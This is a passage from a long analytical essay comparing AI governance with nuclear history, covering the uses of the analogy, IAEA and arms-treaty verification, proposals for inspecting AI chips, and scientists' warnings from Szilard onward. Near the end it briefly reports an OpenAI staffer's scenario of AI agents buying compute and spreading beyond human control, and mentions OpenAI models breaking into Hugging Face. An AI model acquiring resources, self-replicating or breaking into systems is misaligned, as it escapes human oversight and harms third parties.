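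Tooze has identified a real bias, because a history written by survivors contains no example of the outcome people fear most. But his complaint applies better to those who cite treaties and deterrence than to those who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which mentions nuclear war as a grave danger, not a success. Some people think the comparison is too mild. Klyman and Piliero quote Elon Musk's view that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons.

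Someone who agrees that the comparison misleads still has to work out whether to worry more or less about AI. AI might be safer than the bomb because its harms could appear gradually enough for people to correct them, or more dangerous because models are easy to copy and can act by themselves. Only evidence about AI can show which of these differences matters more.

### What the comparison is good for

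Hatz gives the fullest defence of the comparison in her review of 43 works. She argues that critics overlook many of its uses. Besides looking for institutions to copy, researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, learn from failed plans and find precedents for bold ones. Hatz says the two technologies need only a little in common for these uses. Sometimes researchers learn from a difference, as when studies of the IAEA found that software would be much harder to monitor than nuclear material, and some researchers turned to regulating chips instead.

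She also shows that "the nuclear analogy" covers several comparisons. Critics who reject the analogy because private firms lead AI are thinking of nuclear weapons, but private companies run many nuclear power stations under a regulator's supervision. Newer studies draw on that experience. One recommends that AI developers, like nuclear plant operators, should have to show that certain risks stay below fixed limits. Another examines nuclear liability law, which typically makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents and requires it to carry insurance.

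The review has a built-in bias, however. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to learn about AI. She left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations. Her sample can show what researchers have done with the comparison, but not how often it has misled people.

Some of the uses she defends also require more similarity than she suggests.

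| Use of nuclear history | Example | What AI must have in common with the nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing a concept | Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) | Little, until someone draws a conclusion from it |
| Learning from a failure | The Baruch Plan | Whatever caused the failure |
| Making bold ideas discussable | International control of chips | Very little |
| Copying a policy | Inspections | The features that made the policy work |
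| Estimating a probability | The chance of extinction | Whatever causes or prevents the catastrophe |

The term MAIM is useful for asking whether states could deter each other's AI projects, but its resemblance to mutual assured destruction may persuade people that they can. Nuclear history also offers precedents for bold action, which make both international control and a new Manhattan Project seem possible but don't show that either would be wise.

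### What it can say about extinction

Hatz's defence is about policy. It does not cover people who cite nuclear history as evidence that AI probably will, or probably will not, kill everyone. Nuclear history can support such a prediction only if some factor affects both dangers.

The most plausible link is humanity's general ability to manage dangerous technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this ability is equally likely to be good or poor, and that the risk of extinction from AI is 2% if it is good and 10% if it is poor. The overall risk is

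½ × 2% + ½ × 10% = 6%

Suppose also that good management would mean a 0.1% yearly risk of nuclear war, and poor management a 1% risk. On the standard calculation, 77 years without nuclear war favour the lower figure by about two to one. The chance that humanity manages such technology well therefore rises from a half to two thirds, and the risk from AI becomes

⅔ × 2% + ⅓ × 10% ≈ 4.7%

The long nuclear peace would lower the estimate by just over a fifth if the same ability matters equally in both cases. The differences critics point to are reasons to doubt that it does. Governments that learned to be careful with bombs may not be able to restrain companies that publish their models, or systems that act without orders. If none of the ability carries over, the estimate stays at 6%.

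The cautionary lessons Hatz describes can also affect an estimate of the risk indirectly. Someone who thinks the risk is low because governments will create an IAEA for AI should raise their estimate if they conclude from nuclear history that such an agency would fail.

Near misses could push the estimate the other way by suggesting that humanity manages dangerous technology poorly. But in this example, evidence about nuclear weapons could only move the estimate within the range of 2% to 10%, and those limits have to come from evidence about AI.

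## Whether AI can be inspected as nuclear material is

Inspectors could probably keep track of the chips that AI companies use for their largest projects, much as they do now with uranium and plutonium. Finding out what the chips are doing would be harder, and nobody has shown that inspectors could do it reliably without learning a company's secrets. AI treaties depend on verification, a means of checking that each party complies, because without it a government that kept its word could fall behind one that cheated.

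### How the IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. It has a legal duty to carry out these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states, and has more than 275 inspectors for the work. Each government declares where its nuclear material is and how much each facility holds. Inspectors then visit and compare the declarations with the material. They count fuel rods and containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

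Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If a container's seal is intact, the last measurement of its contents still holds. In one annual count, the American Nuclear Society listed 24,800 seals and 1,563 surveillance cameras. Inspectors also compare each building with its declared floor plan to check for undeclared rooms.

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb, allowing for waste. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives this amount as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could make a bomb from the material.

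Critics think these quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut them to about an eighth. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, which supports the critics' view.

Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they take random samples. If someone has tampered with a share *f* of the containers and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered container is about

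1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a plant stores 1,000 cans of plutonium and its operator secretly takes 80 grams from each of 100 cans, 8 kg in all. Inspectors who tested 22 cans would have a 90% chance of finding one that was short. If the operator emptied a few cans instead, inspectors could expose the theft by weighing every can quickly. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

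### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Safeguards originally covered only the facilities that governments declared. Iraq accepted them and then ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The IAEA learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The negotiators who designed the system around 1970 knowingly left this gap. According to experts cited by Baker, they expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, thought most countries could not build them, and knew that governments would not let foreigners search wherever they liked.

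The Additional Protocol of 1997 narrowed the gap. A government that accepts it must report more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at a day's notice and, with some restrictions, take samples almost anywhere in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away completely. In Iran, this method revealed uranium particles at three undeclared sites.

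Baker found no case of a country diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under safeguards, or building a secret fuel plant while under the Additional Protocol. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because hardly any country under the protocol is known to have tried to build a bomb. Inspectors also depend on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

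Inspectors also depend on governments to let them in. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA has had no access to key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that its inspectors had made only one check in Iran in over six months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. He is most worried about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a figure from Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors measured the stockpile before the war but now cannot confirm where all of it is.

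### How treaty inspectors counted missiles

The IAEA is a poor precedent for inspecting great powers. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, accept its safeguards voluntarily and only at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to check each other's missiles.

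Under the INF Treaty's ban on intermediate-range missiles, each side told the other where its missiles were and let inspectors visit at short notice to count and measure them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years. They checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned SS-20 missile. The factory also made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so the inspectors used an industrial X-ray machine to tell the two apart. *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Glaser, 2024) gives a total of about 850 inspections under the treaty.

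START I extended inspections to long-range missiles and banned most encryption of data from test flights. Under New START, inspectors picked a missile and looked at its opened nose, where a soft cover hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them by their bulges. Both sides also used satellites to look for weapons at undeclared sites.

These inspectors had two advantages that AI inspectors might lack. A missile is a large object with one purpose, and a few hidden missiles would hardly have mattered when each side had thousands of warheads. A single secret AI project might defeat the purpose of a treaty. In that respect, inspecting AI is more like the IAEA's work, where one undetected bomb is a serious failure.

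### What inspectors could count in AI

Nobody can yet inspect an AI model and establish what it will do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls current methods for examining a model's internals inadequate for this. It describes compute, meaning the specialised chips and the processing they do, as one of the most promising things to check instead.

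Advanced chips are easier to track from the start than uranium, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and a handful of firms supply the memory. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. But China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

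| Nuclear method | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of uranium and plutonium | A register of advanced chips | Companies have already sold millions of chips |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras and guarded exits at data centres | Companies fear for their secrets |
| Checks on floor plans | The same | Finds hidden rooms only at declared sites |
| Satellites | Images of construction, heat and power lines | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
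| Swabs for radioactive particles | None | Chips leave no such trace |

Most of the methods in the table need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible checks, rates monitoring data centre exits as highly feasible within two years and cites START as a model. Data centres already have fences and cameras, which inspectors could share or replace with their own.

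Sampling would help here too. If a company had secretly removed 1% of the chips from a data centre, inspectors who looked for about 230 chips chosen at random from its register would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. They would need roughly the same number whether the site held 20,000 chips or 200,000.

Inspectors could also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. The catalogue warns that this is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones. Inspectors could require companies to report large training runs and then look for implausible explanations of how they used their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) gives the example of a big AI company that says it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

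### What has no nuclear counterpart

Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium or plutonium because they are not radioactive. A large data centre is still conspicuous, but a few hundred chips in an office building would not be.

Nuclear material also retains evidence of its past. In the early 1990s, inspectors took samples in North Korea and worked out that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. An ordinary chip keeps no permanent record of its calculations. Inspectors could see that a company had 50,000 chips and still not know whether it had used them last month to design drugs or to train a forbidden model.

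The same data centre can both train AI models and run them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let companies keep running existing AI services but ban large training runs. It suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because training a large model usually requires much more traffic between chips than running one does. This might work for now, but developers increasingly train models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, and most of that computing looks like ordinary use.

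If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is powered off. But this rule would be very expensive for governments, because it would shut down permitted services along with forbidden research.

A trained model, unlike a bomb, can also be copied. Inspectors watched the superpowers cut up and crush missiles, and could be confident that those missiles were gone. Inspectors who watched a company delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would not know whether copies existed elsewhere.

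Many companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one such model, is only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. The full gap is probably larger, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

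Since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, a treaty would have to stop dangerous models at the training stage and cover companies that publish their models as well as those that sell them. If other companies stay only months behind the leading ones, limiting only the leaders would delay dangerous abilities by months.

### A threshold that keeps falling

Physics limits how far better designs can reduce the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability, by contrast, falls every year as researchers find more efficient methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

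If the compute needed today is *C*₀ and it halves every eight months, the amount needed after *t* months is

*C* = *C*₀ × ½^(*t*/8)

The table starts with a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 from 2022, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips running for 90 days | Power |
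|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 6 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 6 | 2 × 10²³ | 60 | 0.09 megawatts |

A project that would fill a large data centre today could fit in a small room six years from now, even without better chips. The trend may not continue at this rate, and the most powerful future systems will probably still need enormous data centres. But a treaty meant to stop anyone from exceeding a fixed level of ability would become harder to police each year. Baker recognises this and suggests lowering the compute threshold over time, which would bring a growing number of ordinary users under inspection.

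Baker and colleagues accept that hidden clusters would be harder to find if developers spread training across many small sites. They think whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still help, because neither depends on a site's size.

### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker did most of the 2023 study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on very large training runs would be no worse than those that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. Baker assumes that chips would have built-in features to support inspection, such as an activity log that an owner could not alter without leaving signs.

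Baker compares three obstacles to inspecting AI with their nuclear equivalents. Companies and governments would worry about revealing secrets, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were and let inspectors stand next to the missiles. Inspections would cost money, though by Baker's rough estimate no more than those of the IAEA, which had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022. AI inspection has no precedent, but governments expanded nuclear inspections gradually, from research reactors to whole countries.

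To make AI inspectable, engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up a modest inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly. This recommendation draws on the IAEA's experience, since many governments took years to accept the Additional Protocol and some still have not.

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports Baker's view on counting chips. The catalogue of mechanisms includes several checks that inspectors could introduce soon, and Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that if a cheat got past one, another might catch them. The forum post *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a draft proposal by Cankaya for letting adversaries check what runs inside a data centre without trusting each other.

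The evidence on checking how a company uses its chips is less encouraging. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. AI has no equally accepted test for whether a system will cause harm. Baker avoids part of this problem by checking the training process instead of the finished model. But the chip features this requires would still have to withstand a government that physically holds the chips and has years to attack them.

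Baker's conclusion therefore seems right if engineers can build the tools, because the remaining problems look similar to ones that governments have already solved. But most of the technical difficulty is in building those tools, and that work was unfinished in 2023 and still is.

### What an "IAEA for AI" could do

The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers several different proposals. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and submit the models to independent tests, most of them run by national AI safety institutes. Such testing goes well beyond the IAEA's work, since its inspectors check whether plutonium is missing and don't have to predict what a new machine might do.

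Politicians have become more interested in the idea. In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for rules on AI like those on nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Days later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission suggested that UN members consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

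The proposal's most serious problem is the absence of the United States and China, which have most of the chips and all of the leading companies. A body that inspected only the signatories would resemble the IAEA too closely, because it would be inspecting the countries least able to build the dangerous systems.

In July 2026 Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was not a great supporter of what people call AI governance, because it is almost impossible to grasp everything that is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He preferred to work with the leading companies to secure some minimum guarantees. His objection is persuasive against a body that tries to supervise all AI, but much less so against one that counts advanced chips.

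Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and recommend creating a new organisation instead of giving the IAEA extra duties. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and an unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection. They favour automatic inspections because governments are often reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

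They also identify two practical problems that supporters of an AI agency tend to overlook. An international inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so the agency would struggle to keep people who could recognise a clever deception. It would also have to revise its procedures constantly. The chemical weapons inspectorate still works largely from rules written in 1997, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

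On present evidence, an agency could keep a reasonably accurate register of large data centres and the chips inside them if the United States and China gave it access. It could not yet certify that nobody was using those chips for forbidden training. Governments could start with the register, as Baker recommends, and add stricter checks if the technology improved.

### A test that would settle the question

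A realistic trial could show whether inspectors can detect banned training. A company would let inspectors into a working data centre with thousands of chips, while a team of its engineers tried to hide a banned training run among permitted work. The inspectors would have to find the run without seeing model weights or customers' data. Some rounds would include no banned run, to measure how often the inspectors raised false alarms.

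To meet the IAEA's standard, inspectors would need to catch at least 90% of the hidden runs. A few successes would not prove that they could, but a perfect record over 29 varied attempts would be strong evidence, because inspectors with a true success rate of 90% would catch 29 runs in a row less than 5% of the time.

The harder trial would be to find an undeclared data centre. One team would try to gather enough chips for a dangerous training run, perhaps across several sites, while another searched for them using sales records, electricity data and satellite images. The organisers would have to repeat the trial with fewer chips as training became more efficient.

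Scientists ran a similar trial on nuclear weapons before governments had agreed on START. In July 1989 Soviet officials let Americans aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, where they used a radiation detector to identify a nuclear warhead inside its launcher. American and Chinese engineers could run the first AI trial on older chips and a harmless model, without either country accepting any limits. If the inspectors failed, a treaty would have to rely on switching chips off. If they passed the trial but could not find hidden data centres, the treaty could restrain known companies, but a government could still cheat in secret.

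## What warnings from scientists and developers changed

The scientists who feared the atomic bomb did little to prevent it, and some of their warnings helped start its development. Public campaigns achieved more, but only once the weapons existed and governments had other reasons to agree. AI developers are in a stranger position than either group because they are building and selling the product they warn about.

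### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and worried from the start about where it might lead. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work, suspected that he wanted money, and disliked secrecy on principle.

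In January 1939, news reached New York that German scientists had split uranium. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes Szilard's later account, in which both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

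Szilard nearly succeeded in keeping fission research out of print. By early April, Fermi had agreed to hold back the New York results, two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a laboratory in Washington had promised to cooperate. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to the journals to prove who was first, but the journals would not print them. The only important group that had not yet agreed was Frédéric Joliot's in Paris.

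Joliot refused to join a pact to withhold publication. He believed in open science, and he expected nuclear power long before any bomb. He also doubted that everyone would keep such an unprecedented pact, which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already made his team's main discovery.

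On 22 April 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each uranium fission releases. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, others wrote to two German ministries, and both countries began official uranium research.

Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. Publishing it could have kept German scientists from making their mistake about graphite. That June the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to American journals and arranged for a committee to review papers on fission before publication. Within weeks scientists were censoring the whole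 field without a government order.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard as a possible model for people worried about AI, is more cautious. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme, which fits her view, although a working graphite reactor might have changed that decision.

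Secrecy can also do little to delay a discovery that several groups are close to making. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who believed that if Germany had hidden the discovery of fission, Americans would have discovered it themselves within a few weeks.

### The warnings that helped start the bomb

Szilard's most famous warning was meant to speed up nuclear research. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and popular histories often treat this as the start of the Manhattan Project.

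Grace and Wellerstein both doubt that the letter had much effect. Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter reached him. By early 1941 his committee had concluded that bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. If nothing had changed after that, Wellerstein thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

A 1940 warning from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, England, mattered more. Their memorandum explained how to build a "super-bomb". They thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because the wind would spread radioactive material and kill large numbers of civilians. But they also thought that Germany might be developing one, that no shelter would protect a city, and that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar weapon" (quoted from Richard Rhodes's history of the project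 in Tallarita, 2026, *Why would anyone build it?*).

A British committee found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed. In 1941 it sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure officials understood this. He convinced Vannevar Bush, who took the work away from the uranium committee and sped it up. There is strong evidence that this warning moved American policy towards building the bomb, since the American programme had been drifting until the British findings arrived.

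### The scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. At a dinner in March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that security officers produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. They conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving the project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His departure made no visible difference to the project, and his colleagues could hardly follow his example because he was forbidden to explain it.

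In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. They predicted "an unlimited armaments race" unless countries reached an agreement immediately after the bomb first appeared, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who were advising the government, considered the proposal and replied, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

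Szilard then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and rejected them. The Nuclear Museum counts 69 signatures from Chicago and 67 from Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it. According to the museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the petition passed from Compton to Groves, who waited until August to send it to the Secretary of War's office. An assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

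Truman did not read the petition, so it cannot have affected the decision to use the bomb. It might have failed even if he had read it, because his advisers had already rejected a similar argument. Many scientists shared the petition's concern. When the head of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them, 72% wanted some kind of demonstration before any military use, and only 15% preferred to use the bomb as a weapon straight away. Few of the petition's signers were able to keep working in the weapons industry after the war.

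The Franck committee correctly warned of an arms race, and its members had more influence later. The group became the basis of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which has kept nuclear danger in public view since 1945. But by then, the scientists' debate had moved from whether to use the bomb to how to control it.

### Universal death and poisoned milk

Bertrand Russell's broadcast after the Castle Bravo test drew many letters, and he decided to turn it into a joint statement by eminent scientists. Einstein agreed to sign days before he died in April 1955. The eleven signatories of the Russell–Einstein manifesto included Rotblat; Percy Bridgman, who had objected to the 1946 bomb tests; and Joliot, who had refused Szilard's request for secrecy.

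Torres writes that hundreds of newspapers, in dozens of languages, carried the Russell-Einstein Manifesto's warning of "universal death". Its signatories called for a conference of scientists, and the first one met in July 1957 at Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Western and Soviet scientists kept meeting under that name throughout the Cold War. The manifesto clearly led to the conferences, but it is hard to show that either changed what governments did.

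The campaign against fallout had a more definite result. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, wheat and milk from northern parts of the country turned out to contain radioactive material in 1959. Researchers in Missouri collected some 300,000 baby teeth and tested them for radioactive strontium, which bones and teeth absorb as if it were calcium. This kind of contamination could alarm parents even if they weren't imagining the end of the world. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered thousands of scientists' signatures for a test ban.

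The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned the nuclear tests that spread fallout around the world but allowed underground tests. The ban matched the disarmament campaign's warnings about fallout, which is fairly good evidence that the campaign mattered. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* credits the campaign with producing the treaty, but this overstates its role. Underground tests were also the hardest to detect, which gave negotiators another reason to exempt them, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both the American and Soviet governments. Pressure from people who wanted to keep testing also shaped the treaty, according to the National Security Archive (2003).

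Once the tests moved underground, most people stopped worrying about fallout, and, as PeaceVoice acknowledges, the pressure to end testing altogether declined. Campaigners had won support by pointing to contaminated milk, and they lost much of that support once the milk was safe. People who want to stop superintelligence could face the same problem. If they win support by pointing to the harm that chatbots do now, governments could address that harm and let work on superintelligence continue.

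### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, launched a campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that most of the public came to support the idea, as did mainstream churches, professional bodies and labour organisations. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history.

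President Reagan opposed the freeze campaign, and in November 1982 he accused "Soviet agents" of instigating it. The next month Congress held up money for the new MX missile. According to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapons programme. But Congress only delayed the missile, and the superpowers never agreed to a freeze. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Many voters evidently liked the proposal but did not base their vote for president on it.

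Historians disagree about what else the movement achieved. Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Reagan's officials adapted their arms control policy to the public mood even as they fought the freeze. An encyclopedia article, *Nuclear Freeze Movement*, emphasises that Reagan changed the debate by making proposals that went further than the freeze. Peterson (2011) notes in *Peace through strength* that historians of Reagan tend to neglect the movement, and that former members have written most of its history.

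These accounts conflict less than they suggest. In November 1981, after huge protests in western Europe, Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused. Six years later, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much the same terms in the INF Treaty. Public pressure probably helped prompt the offer, but Gorbachev's rise to power better explains why the Soviet Union accepted it. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War*, which argues that popular movements were influential, notes that people on the American right instead credit Reagan's military build-up.

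### Why people build what they fear

Tallarita read Rhodes's book to find out why scientists kept working on a weapon they knew could be catastrophic. He hoped this would help him understand people at AI companies who think superintelligence might destroy civilisation.

Tallarita starts with inevitability. Oppenheimer said that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build a nuclear bomb sooner or later. He began taking sleeping pills, and told an interviewer 28 years later that he had not missed a night since. If somebody is bound to build a technology, there seems little point in asking whether anyone should. Tallarita considers it extremely likely that people will build superintelligence if it is possible.

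That argument applies better to a discovery than to a project. Several laboratories were close to finding fission, but making a bomb took a vast government programme, which Germany never attempted. Superintelligence seems likely to need enormous investment too. Even if someone will eventually build it, people can still influence when it is built and with what precautions. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility.

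Frisch and Peierls cited fear of the enemy. That fear explains why many scientists joined the bomb project, but not why they stayed after Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb. When Rotblat asked them why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He wrote this some forty years later, and people may not have told him everything, but his account suggests that a project can easily continue after the fear that started it has gone.

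Governments had another motive, because nuclear weapons became a mark of national power. Tallarita cites the diplomat Richard Butler, who found that countries with the bomb could not persuade others that only its owners needed it for their security.

The last reason is disbelief. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever learned to release the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he trusted that nature would keep anyone from learning how. Tallarita similarly admits that the danger of superintelligence has not meaningfully affected his life choices, though he read Nick Bostrom's book on the subject in 2015 and has pestered his friends about it for years. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* suggests that most people are calm because they doubt that anyone can or will build superintelligence, not because they are confident it would go well.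 A person can therefore sincerely state a 10% chance of extinction without changing their daily routine.

### Developers who warn and sell

Fear of AI has encouraged people to build it. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to develop powerful AI alone. Several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more attention to safety. Whatever the two companies have done to make AI safer, they are among the strongest competitors in the field.

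Staff at AI companies now issue some of the most serious warnings. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI. He described AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

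People who think these warnings are sincere argue that a company that stopped alone would lose its position and its rivals would carry on. A frightened executive could therefore reasonably keep going while asking governments to restrain everyone. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, used the same reasoning about countries: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Some employees have also given up good jobs. Philbrick (2026), in *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*, reports that Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, then left in disappointment.

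The less charitable reading is that warnings are good for business. They make a product sound powerful and its maker sound responsible, and strict rules could keep out smaller competitors. A company also risks little by asking a government to act if it expects the government to do nothing. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

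Both readings can be true of the same company, since a worried chief scientist and a lobbyist may want different things. How a company responds to a rule that would cost it money is better evidence than what its staff write. Bores's example counts against OpenAI. The company did pause part of its development in response to its models breaking into Hugging Face, which counts in its favour, though years of earlier warnings had not led it to do so.

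People's motives for warning of a danger are a poor guide to whether it is real. British physicists distrusted Szilard partly because his patent made him look greedy, but he was right that a chain reaction could produce a bomb. An AI developer could also give a sincere warning that turns out to be wrong.

### What the public expected

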